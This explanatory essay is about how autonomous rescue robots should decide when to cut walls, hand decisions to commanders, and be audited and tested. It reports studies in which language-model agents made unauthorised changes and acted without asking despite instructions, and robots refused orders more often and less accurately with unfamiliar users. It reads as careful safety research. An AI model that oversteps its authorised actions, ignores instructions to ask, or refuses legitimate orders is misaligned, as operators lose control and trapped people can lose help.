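More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise the weight after each harmful outcome and lower it after safe ones. This method is better suited to software that can be allowed to learn from its failures than to a rescue. Other work measures the side effects of AI agents that work on computers. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless task but does unintended damage along the way.

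*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a side effect differently, in a way that may be more useful for rescue. For each of 201 office tasks, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as damage. The 11 language models they tested made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Among runs counted as achieving the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, or 4.1% after excluding ambiguous tasks, which automatically counted as successes.

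In the ambiguous tasks, the models acted without asking for clarification 38.8% of the time, even though they had instructions to ask. One such task was a request to forward an email when two emails matched the description. Newer models may do better.

A list of authorised changes would work like the damage limit for each job suggested earlier, and it is much easier to write than a value for everything in the building. But unlike sending an email, cutting an authorised panel can shift weight onto a wall that isn't on the list, so the robot would still have to watch the cracks.

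### A robot that may change its task

The designers also have to decide whether the robot may depart from its orders when it finds another victim. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) compares five answers in a simulation. The rescue vehicle is assigned one victim but has room for two. It moves around a 20-by-20 grid containing five victims and five hazard zones. It can no longer rescue a victim who has waited more than 45 time units, and entering a hazard zone breaks a rule. The researchers ran 1,000 random layouts twice, once with hazards that slowed the vehicle down and once with hazards that had no physical effect.

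| Type of agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim rescued when hazards had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81% |

The utilitarian agent stops for a victim within five squares if doing so raises this score:

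*100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time*

The utilitarian agent calculates the score only up to the moment it picks up the extra victim. If the detour causes the assigned victim to die ten steps later, the agent doesn't count that death. This short-sightedness partly explains its poor record, and a utilitarian agent that planned further ahead might do better.

The dutiful agent did well in both versions. When hazards had no effect, it rescued 1.54 people on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When each step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one, the amoral agent's success rate with the assigned victim fell to 73%, while the dutiful agent's stayed at 81%. Keeping a promise to the assigned victim didn't reduce the total number of people the dutiful agent saved.

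The results also show that a rule can prevent rescues. In the version where hazards had no effect, the deontic and dutiful agents still failed to rescue 19% of assigned victims, while the amoral agent rescued all of them. The five hazard zones, each 4 by 4 squares, cover nearly a fifth of the grid, so these agents most likely abandoned anyone who lay inside one. Real rescuers often have to look for people in such places, so a ban on entering them needs exceptions that the simulation doesn't have.

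A world this simple leaves out most of the difficulty at the partition. The agents can calculate whether they will reach someone in time, but a real robot can't determine how many minutes a trapped person has left. In the simple world, loading a victim takes no time and never injures anyone. There are no walls to cut, and victims can't refuse help. The agents also can't radio for another crew, though doing so may be better than following any of the five policies.

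Even so, "Help others if you can still keep your promise" is a sensible default for a robot. The robot should also report each new person it finds immediately, so that the commander can change its assignment.

### Rules learned from people or written in words

Designers can also try to learn the constraints from people. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their actions. Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well a machine could learn to avoid side effects in general this way, and expected this to depend on how varied its examples were. If every recorded crew cuts plasterboard midway between two timbers, the robot may learn to cut in the middle of any wall, even one with a timber there.

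Lindner and colleagues describe another approach, which is to infer what people value from the state in which they have left their surroundings. Like a penalty on change, it works better in a tidy office than in a building after an explosion.

Language models offer something closer to common sense. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind created "constitutions" for robots, lists of rules in ordinary language that go into a model's instructions. They generated most of the rules automatically. They used one model to generate ideas for dangerous additions to photographs of homes and offices, and another to edit the pictures. The first model then generated good and bad actions, with rules to prevent the bad ones. They also used hospital injury reports.

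The researchers tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which includes questions such as whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. Judgements based on the best constitution matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than those based on constitutions that people had written. Having a model automatically amend rules that were too crude raised one constitution's match rate from 68.7% to 80.6%.

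This approach handles exceptions that a fixed list would not. In one example, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg is acceptable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for a robot butler clearing a dinner table. A fire service could also read and change its robot's constitution, which it can't do with a rule that exists only in a trained network's weights. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because rules have to fit local law and culture. They found that a long, detailed constitution was more robust when the underlying model was compromised, whereas a short one relies more on the model already tending to behave well.

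But a robot can have the right rule and still lack the facts it needs to apply it. A language model may correctly state that a load-bearing wall shouldn't be cut and still direct the robot to cut one, because plaster hides the timber. The benchmark gives the model a picture or a description and doesn't test whether it can find out what is behind a wall. The planning studies by Zhang, Farag and their colleagues, discussed at the start, had the same limitation and used ordinary household tasks. An agreement rate of 84.3% on everyday dangers therefore doesn't estimate how often a robot would be right in a collapsed flat.

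These methods also come without guarantees. Sifakis writes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which AI components alone can't currently guarantee. Testing for that rate would be impractical, because a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure to be 95% confident of it, or some 34,000 years for a single robot.

A rescue robot doesn't need to be that reliable, because in the example waiting already carries a 30% risk of death. But the fire service needs to know how often the robot mistakes a load-bearing wall for an ordinary one, which it can measure by testing the robot on walls of known construction.

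### Decisions rescuers want to keep

Rescuers may want to make some decisions themselves even if a machine would make them well. Few researchers have asked them about this. *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues, 2017) reports on workshops with rescue workers in a European research project called TRADR. One concern was that medical staff may find it harder to sort casualties or give advice through a machine, and that a trapped person could be badly shocked if a robot appeared with no human nearby. Another was that it may be unclear whom to blame when an unsupervised robot causes harm.

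For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) talked to eight police officers from five departments in Virginia about searching for missing people. The officers were open to help from robots, partly because they were short of staff. The researchers concluded that robots should take on repetitive work, such as searching the same pavements and riverbanks again, while officers kept work that depends on judgement, such as interviewing families, coordinating units and negotiating access to property. The study was small, the fleet was hypothetical, and the officers searched for people who had wandered off, not people under rubble. Its conclusions may still apply to building collapses, where someone also has to talk to the family and decide between competing reports.

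People should also make some decisions that look technical. Brandão and colleagues (2020) give the example of a drone that searches outwards from a base in a city centre. If most people living in the centre are students, the drone will find many people quickly, but it will reach older people last, although they are less likely to survive a delay. The choice of route therefore affects who gets help first, though an engineer might regard it as a matter of battery life.

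Responders would accept a machine that makes some mistakes. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders in eight countries about software that interprets a scene. On average, they would trust its output at 74.6% accuracy and find it useful at 67.8%. One said any level of accuracy was fine as long as responders knew the level.

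Classifying 75% of walls correctly may be good enough for information that a person will check, but not for permission to cut. Suppose 30 of 100 walls carry a load and the robot classifies 75% of each kind correctly. It will label 60 walls safe to cut, but about one in eight of those will carry a load.

Chitikena, Sanfilippo and Ma (2023) argue in *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* that developers should consider ethical issues while designing the robot. For the partition, the fire service and the designers should therefore agree in advance which decisions the robot must hand to a human. A reasonable list would include choosing between two casualties, accepting a serious injury to save a life, cutting anything that may carry a load, and ending a search.

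### A handover rule for the partition

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a machine could ask a person when the side-effect penalty is high. This is a better use of the penalty in a rescue. The formula couldn't distinguish the panel from the timber, but it did identify both cuts as irreversible, and a person can decide whether the cut is worthwhile.

Before the mission, the commander approves a list of actions for the job. At the partition, the robot may move loose debris, drill a small inspection hole and talk to the person. It must stop and ask if any of the following happens:

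- The next action isn't on the approved list.
- A crack widens, something shifts or the person cries out.
- The robot detects another casualty.
- The person refuses help, stops answering or gives answers that make no sense.
- The best option changes when the robot varies its estimates within their margins of error.

The last condition applies to the choice between cutting and dragging, which differ by only three percentage points of survival.

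Zhou and colleagues recommend that whenever software suggests a change of plan, it should specify what has changed, what prompted the suggestion and what is still uncertain. At the partition, the robot could report that it has found an adult who is talking, that it could cut out a panel in 14 minutes, that it can't tell whether the panel supports the floor, and that the crew is 40 minutes away. It should attach a picture and ask only whether it may cut.

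While it waits, the robot switches off the saw but keeps supporting anything it is holding up. It stays out of the only passage if it can. It leaves a light on, tells the person that it has asked for help, and asks whether they can move their legs. It can also drill the inspection hole, since the commander has already approved that, and include what it finds in its next message. It repeats its request for help every minute with the latest figures.

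The designers also have to decide how long the robot should wait for an answer. In the table, survival falls from 85% to 70% as the rescue time rises from 14 to 40 minutes, or by about 0.6 percentage points a minute. Five minutes of waiting therefore lowers the trapped person's chance of survival by about three points. Suppose someone with the building's plans could show the robot where to cut and so reduce the risk to the neighbour from 4% to 1%, a gain of three points. The robot should then wait at most about five minutes for this answer. If it has to drive back to find a signal, as in the earlier example, getting the answer takes nearly eight minutes, and the trapped person loses more than the neighbour gains. The commander should settle such questions before the robot goes out of range.

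If nobody answers within five minutes, the robot does the following:

1. It sends the question to a second person, whom the commander named before the mission.
2. If that person doesn't answer within a minute, it checks whether the commander approved a default for this situation. The default might be to cut one panel if the inspection hole shows no timber, pipe or cable behind it and the joists above don't rest on that wall.
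3. If there is no default, or the robot can't confirm the conditions, it stays with the person and keeps asking.
4. It doesn't drag anyone whose limbs it hasn't checked, unless fire or water is about to reach them.

Under this rule, silence can only trigger a default that a named officer has already approved and is responsible for. People may die as a result when the commander did not foresee the situation. In the example, the chance of survival is 15 percentage points lower if the robot waits for the crew than if it cuts. A service that finds this unacceptable should approve more defaults, after testing how well the robot recognises the conditions for them.

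A language model shouldn't enforce the stop. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had clear instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but often acted without asking. It would be safer for a separate, simple program to keep the saw switched off until the program receives an approval or confirms that the conditions for a default are met.

Operators also need enough time to answer the robots' questions. If one operator supervises six robots, each robot asks a question every ten minutes, and each answer takes two minutes, the operator has 12 minutes of work in every ten. The queue would keep growing, and robots would start to fall back on their defaults. With four robots, the operator has eight minutes of work in every ten, which leaves little time to study a difficult picture, so three may be a better limit.

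## Checking afterwards whether the rules were kept

A fire service that gives its robot a handover rule still has to find out whether the robot follows it at real incidents. Services already check in several ways whether their crews follow the rules. These checks are better at finding poor equipment and missed training than at judging what a commander decided at the door. They also cover some deaths much more closely than others, and a service that audited its robots the same way would have the same fault.

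### Who judges a rescue

The first check is usually a debrief, in which the crew talks through the job at the scene or back at the station. In the US Army's version, the after-action review, participants discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why the two differed and what to change. In 2013 the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled studies of debriefs and estimated that they improve performance by about a quarter. But a firefighter who broke a rule has to admit it in front of colleagues, and perhaps in front of the officer who decides on promotions.

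Since 2005, American firefighters have also been able to send confidential reports to a national near-miss system modelled on the one in aviation. The reports are useful for training, but nobody can calculate from them how often near misses happen, because an unknown number go unreported.

Outsiders usually get involved after a death or on a fixed schedule. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, investigates firefighters' deaths. In England, an inspectorate called HMICFRS inspects fire services, and coroners investigate unnatural deaths of any kind. Teams that search collapsed buildings abroad can ask for an international classification under the INSARAG guidelines.

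| Check | Who judges | Against what standard | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debrief | The crew and its officers | Procedures and their own expectations | The service can change its practice |
| Near-miss report | The person reporting, then reviewers | No fixed standard | None |
| US firefighter death investigation | Federal investigators | Safety standards, textbooks and research | None, and departments may decline |
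| English inspection | HMICFRS | Published criteria for a well-run service | Can demand information but not changes |
| Inquest in England and Wales | A coroner, sometimes with a jury | Who died, and when, where and how | Can summon witnesses and demand a written reply to concerns |
| UK public inquiry | A chair, often a retired judge | Terms of reference from a minister | Can summon witnesses but not enforce recommendations |
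| International team classification | Rescuers from other countries | The INSARAG guidelines | Can withhold the classification |

NIOSH's *Fire Fighter Fatality Investigation and Prevention Program* describes free, voluntary investigations that don't enforce safety law or assign blame. This probably makes witnesses more willing to talk. The programme is small, with only eight employees working on department investigations in April 2025. That month, seven of them received layoff notices and the option to request an investigation disappeared from the programme's website, according to FireRescue1's *Fire Fighter Fatality Investigation and Prevention program once again accepting investigation requests*. The government revoked those notices on 13 May. It moved to reinstate hundreds of other NIOSH staff the following January, according to ABC News' *Administration reinstates hundreds of health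 and safety officials who were laid off* (2026).

HMICFRS grades whole services. Its inspectors check whether commanders have up-to-date training and assessments, but they don't normally review individual rescues to decide whether the commander was right. They have repeatedly criticised services for doing the same work in very different ways without a good reason. A robot designer who asked two English services for their rules could find the same differences.

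Coroners and inquiries examine individual decisions, sometimes minute by minute, as the Galston inquiry did. A coroner who thinks that others could die in the same way must report the concern to whoever could act on it. The recipient has 56 days to reply, but can refuse to act. After six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, in 2009, the coroner asked the fire brigade to review its training of commanders and its handling of calls from trapped residents. After the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, the public inquiry found that the brigade had failed to learn properly from Lakanal House.

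The international classification of rescue teams comes closest to a direct check of conduct. A team seeking the highest grade, "heavy", works at a simulated collapse for at least 36 hours while experienced rescuers from other countries assess its management, search, rescue, medical care and logistics. It has to repeat the exercise every five years. The assessors can see whether the team shores up the structure before cutting into it, and they can find out which casualties it missed because the organisers placed them. However, a government can still admit unclassified teams after a disaster, and the assessors do not observe classified teams during real rescues.

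### What changes after a death

In 2006, Peterson, Witt and colleagues surveyed 1,751 fire departments across the United States about the NIOSH reports (*Fire Fighter Fatality Investigation and Prevention Program*, 2010). About 53% of the officers who answered had read a report in the previous year, and 35% of departments had updated procedures because of the reports' recommendations.

A new procedure didn't always change behaviour. About 84% of departments required seat belts in emergency vehicles, but the officers thought only 55% of firefighters wore them always or most of the time. The seat belt rule takes no judgement, anyone in the cab can check whether it is being followed, and it protects the person who has to follow it, but none of this is true of rules about entering burning buildings.

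The survey also relied on officers' accounts of their own departments. About 84% said they set up a command structure at most or all building fires, but firefighters in four of the six discussion groups complained of "a lot of freelancing". When Peterson and colleagues asked what an incident commander's duties included, 91% of officers listed an initial assessment but only 52% listed a plan for managing risk.

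Fire departments that had been investigated after a firefighter's death were more likely to require vehicle safety training than those that had lost a firefighter without an investigation. This is some evidence that investigations change what departments do, but participation is voluntary, so the more safety-minded departments may have been more willing to take part.

The recommendations have changed little. Hard, Marsh and colleagues (2019), in *Summary of recommendations from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health*, counted 1,067 of them in reports completed from 2006 to 2014. After deaths from medical causes, the two most common were medical screening and fitness programmes, as in 1998–2005. After deaths from injury, training came first, then procedures and incident command. The earlier count had grouped training with procedures, so its separate listing does not mark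 a new concern. Strategy and tactics, the category that includes weighing risk against gain, rose from sixth place to fourth.

Investigators write reports only after a death, so they keep seeing departments where something was still wrong and miss those that took the advice and avoided a death. Their reports therefore can't show that every department ignores the advice. A fair test would compare death rates in departments that did and didn't adopt a recommendation, allowing for how many dangerous fires each attends.

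The kind of recommendation probably matters too. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examined 300 health care investigations and the 1,006 recommendations they produced. The researchers rated the strength of each recommendation on a US Department of Veterans Affairs scale that ranks changes to equipment or the workplace above reminders to be careful. Only 6% of the ratings were "strong", while 43% were "weak", most often for training and education. A robot's manufacturer can do better, because a lock that keeps the saw off until the inspection hole is drilled works on every shift.

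### Judging a decision by its result

Investigators usually know how a rescue ended before they review the decisions made during it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 how knowing the outcome can distort judgment. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated his doctor's decision to operate as better when the man lived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

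The earlier experiment had a small sample of twenty students, each of whom saw both outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and again found that the outcome biased people's judgments of the decision. This design is closer to an investigator's position, because an investigator also sees only one outcome.

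Expertise doesn't remove the bias. In 1991 the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured, varying only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

A fire service can reduce the problem by having some reviewers read the file only up to the moment of decision. This is easier with a robot, because the service can stop its recording there and ask reviewers what it should do next. Reviewers still need outcomes to check whether the risk estimates were accurate. If a commander thinks an entry carries a 1% chance of a death, one death is little evidence that the estimate was wrong. But if the estimate were right, five deaths in 100 such entries would happen only about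 once in 300 times, so it was almost certainly too low.

### The deaths that get less attention

From 2006 to 2014, NIOSH completed investigations of 306 of 742 firefighter deaths (41%), according to Hard and colleagues. Fires in the United States kill more than 3,000 civilians in a typical year. Local and state investigators look for the cause of those fires, but no comparable federal programme examines whether a crew could have reached a victim and decided not to go in.

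In the earlier invented example, a neighbour reports a man in bed. Across 1,000 such fires, ten firefighters die when crews enter, and 30 residents are saved. If the department stopped entering, federal investigators would have ten fewer deaths to study. The 30 additional dead residents would be counted in the house fire statistics, so a chief who read only the investigation reports would think the policy had worked.

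Investigators who study only losses will mostly recommend more caution, and each recommendation may be right. But nobody, including the Firefighter Rescue Survey, collects the cases that would show when caution went too far.

Reviews are less one-sided in England, because a coroner examines a resident's death as well as a firefighter's. Very large disasters also get a full examination. After the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene, and a public inquiry spent months examining why. It concluded that one of the 22 people who died would probably have survived with better emergency care. A public inquiry is unlikely when one person dies alone at home while a crew waits outside.

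Robots could make the imbalance worse. A service that loses a robot in a fire has a wreck to examine and a bill to pay, but it may have no sign that a robot passed an unconscious woman. The service should therefore record what later searchers find in every room or void that the robot left unsearched or reported empty.

### What the standard robot tests measure

The US standards institute NIST has spent about two decades developing tests for response robots, and the standards body ASTM International publishes these tests. In the mobility tests, a robot crosses gaps, hurdles, stairs, ramps and fields of uneven blocks. Sensor tests measure how small a symbol the operator can make out through the camera. Other tests cover radio range, towing, speed, and how long the robot runs on one battery. The operator sits where they can't see or hear the robot, and repeats each task enough times to estimate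 reliability. Most of the tests have no pass mark, so the buyer decides what is good enough.

A fire service needs these results, because a robot that falls down the stairs can't reach the person at the top, let alone follow the rules for treating them. But a robot could cross every obstacle and still block the only exit. No standard test scores whether a robot closes a door behind it, stops when someone cries out, or asks before it cuts. The closest is a maze search test, which measures how thoroughly the operator and robot cover the area.

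Harm can be scored, though. Robots in early RoboCup Rescue competitions, held in NIST's mock disaster buildings, lost points for bumping into simulated victims.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

A much larger test of robots among casualties ended in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final's scenario, in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some lay in collapsed buildings and basements, some sat slumped in cars, and others wandered around asking for help. The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won with its own drones and three Spot robot dogs. DARPA awarded it $1.5 million and the runner-up, DART, $500,000.

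DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes the competition's two parts. Robots first took separate tests of finding casualties, sorting them quickly, identifying injuries and measuring vital signs. Teams that passed at full autonomy went on to work with human medics. In this second part, half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the robots located and sorted people, 20% on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they "expired", and 30% on decisions about evacuation.

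Unlike most death investigations, this scoring counts the people nobody reached. The organisers know where all the casualties are, so a team loses points for anyone who dies without being found.

The published scoring deducts points for false alarms in the finding test, but apparently not for hurting a casualty, blocking a stretcher or bringing down debris. Teams also got a 15-point bonus if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. If the main score is out of 100, that bonus is worth as much as treating three-quarters of the severely injured. The bonus makes sense for a competition meant to advance autonomy, but a fire service that copied it would be rewarding robots for not requesting human help.

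DART won three of the four separate tests and RoboScout won only the vital signs test, but RoboScout did better with the medics. Scores on parts of the job are therefore a poor guide to performance on the whole job. Results also depend on conditions. In the 2025 event, reported in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, DART had the best score in one scenario but came fourth in the one held at night.

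A robot will miss casualties that people recognise easily if its training data contained nothing similar. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, team member Gaus gives the examples of someone half-buried in rubble, hidden by leaves or missing a limb. A service should include such casualties in its own tests and keep the pictures from the manufacturer.

### Robots that refuse

Sometimes a robot should not do what its operator asked. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot receives orders whose risk is uncertain. The robot can obey, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. They trained four agents by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for harm.

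With simulated users like those in training, the agents' rate of unsafe obedience was between 1.3% and 1.9%, depending on the method. With unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates, it rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%. The agents also refused more often, and their refusals matched the truly risky orders less well. According to the paper's abstract, one method, which blocks obedience when the estimated risk is high, "eliminates unsafe compliance". In the results, that method had the lowest rates of the four, but they were 1.3% and 8.3%, not zero.

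Kuzmenko and Shvai's measure of unsafe obedience also has a form of outcome bias, because it counts obeying a risky order only if the simulated harm then happens. A simple program that obeys every order scores 70.2% for unsafe obedience, although it obeyed every risky one. A rescue robot that cuts through a load-bearing timber should be counted as failing even if nothing collapses.

The most useful result for a designer is that one agent's unsafe obedience with familiar users rose from 1.7% to 5.0% when it could no longer ask for clarification or propose an alternative. This supports giving a robot a way to ask, at least in this simulation.

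The human part of the study is harder to apply to rescue. Fifty-four people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, rated robots in short written scenes. On a seven-point scale, their trust averaged 2.8 for robots that obeyed and more than 6 for those that refused politely. But all the requests were plainly unsafe, such as lifting a crate heavier than the robot's rated capacity. At a collapsed building, nearly every order is dangerous, and a trapped person may die if the robot refuses.

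### A test plan for conduct

A fire service could test a robot's conduct in a mock flat with replaceable walls and realistic dummies. The basic test would be a pair of scenarios that differ in a single fact. If the robot should act differently in the two scenarios but doesn't, either its sensors missed the fact or its rules gave the fact too little weight.

| The scenario | The one change | What the robot should do differently |
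|---|---|---|
| A quiet flat with a locked door | Someone coughs inside | Report a person and ask for wider permission |
| A panel approved for cutting | The inspection hole shows a timber | Leave the panel alone and report the timber |
| A person ready to be pulled free | The person says no | Stop, explain and call the operator |
| An open door near a fire | A hose runs through the doorway | Leave the door open |
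| Two unexplored passages | Knocking comes from the smaller one | Search the smaller one first |
| A person calling for help | The voice has a different accent | Nothing |

The last pair tests whether the robot ignores a fact that shouldn't matter. Testers should run the pairs in random order and vary the lighting, furniture and dust, so that the robot can't pass by recognising the test.

The robot should log its reasons before it acts, including the sensor readings it used, the options it rejected and the rule it used to choose. An explanation written later could be as unreliable as the captain's "sixth sense". Testers can check a logged reason by repeating the run without the condition it cites. If the robot logged a widening crack as its reason for stopping, but stops again when there is no crack, the log was wrong or incomplete.

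To decide what counts as right, the service needs a panel of commanders and some firefighters, and it has to measure how much they disagree before it grades the robot. Suppose 20 panel members judge each case alone, without hearing how it ended. In one case, 19 would wait and one would cut, so the robot should wait. In another, 12 would wait and eight would cut. A robot that waits in the second case will match only 60% of the panel, and no other choice would match more. No robot could meet a contract that demanded 90% agreement on such cases. When the panel is split, testers can fairly ask that the robot hand over the decision.

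Some of the panel should also see the same cases again a few weeks later, described differently. If many change their answers, even the 19-to-one cases may be less reliable than they look. A panel can also agree and still be wrong, as British crews were about spinal injuries for decades, so medical or structural measurements should take precedence over its judgement where they exist.

Testers should then repeat the same scenarios and disconnect communications at the worst moments, such as when the robot is holding up debris, or has just found someone and told them that help is coming. They should also try a slow link. If the operator approves a cut but the message arrives a minute later, after a crack has widened, a robot that goes ahead breaks the rule even though it is obeying its operator. Each approval should therefore expire when the conditions it was based on change.

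### How many trials are enough

A clean test record can hide a rare failure. If a robot wrongly cuts a load-bearing wall with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without doing so is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 1%, the robot has a 74% chance of passing 30 trials without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the testers need 299 trials without a mistake, enough to bring that chance down to 5%. The table gives the numbers for three limits, assuming half an hour per trial.

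| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Hours of testing | Trials needed if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 | 4,742 |

The testers have to choose between the second and last columns before they start. If they keep adding trials after each failure until the numbers look good, the 95% no longer holds.

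A trial counts only if the robot could make the mistake in it. If 30% of walls are load-bearing, finding 299 load-bearing ones takes about 1,000 randomly chosen walls, so it is cheaper to build load-bearing walls on purpose. The trials also have to differ enough from one another. Ten runs in each of 30 layouts make 300 trials, but if the robot gets a layout either right every time or wrong every time, the service has effectively run only 30 tests and can rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

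Simulation can supply thousands more test runs if someone has checked the simulated walls against real ones. After a software update that affects how the robot recognises walls, the count of test runs has to restart from zero. A service with 150 hours for testing might reasonably test for the one or two mistakes that could kill several people, and require a person's approval for everything it hasn't tested as thoroughly.

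### Who answers for the robot's choice

If a robot cuts the wrong timber and the floor collapses and kills a neighbour, a coroner will want to question somebody. The commander can answer for sending the robot in and for the defaults approved beforehand. The fire service can answer for buying it, testing it and deciding how many robots one operator supervises. If the log shows that the robot mistook a timber for plasterboard, the manufacturer has to explain why.

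In practice, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. An operator who supervises six robots and has two minutes to answer each question would be at high risk of this. Investigators should first ask how much time and information the operator had, and then why the operator pressed "approve".

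The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It exempts machines designed for the military or the police, but has no general exemption for fire services. A supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. If a machine's safety functions depend on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

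The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients or prioritise the dispatch of fire and ambulance crews. A robot that sorts casualties could fall into this group whatever its physical form. Providers of such systems must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible, and users must assign that oversight to competent people. When the Act was passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They also wanted to spare machinery makers overlapping rules, so a robot's manufacturer may meet some of the AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation.

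The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for rescue, since an inquest can open much later and the Grenfell inquiry finished more than seven years after the fire. A fire service should keep the full record of any job in which someone died, was injured or was not found.

People injured by a defective robot will find it easier to claim against its maker under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. They don't have to prove negligence, but they generally have to show a defect, and a robot that caused harm by following a reasonable rule may not have been defective. The service that approved the rule would then have to defend it. In Britain, which is outside these EU rules, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a named company to answer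 for how an authorised self-driving car drives. No equivalent exists for rescue robots, so a British fire service would have to name the responsible company in its contract.
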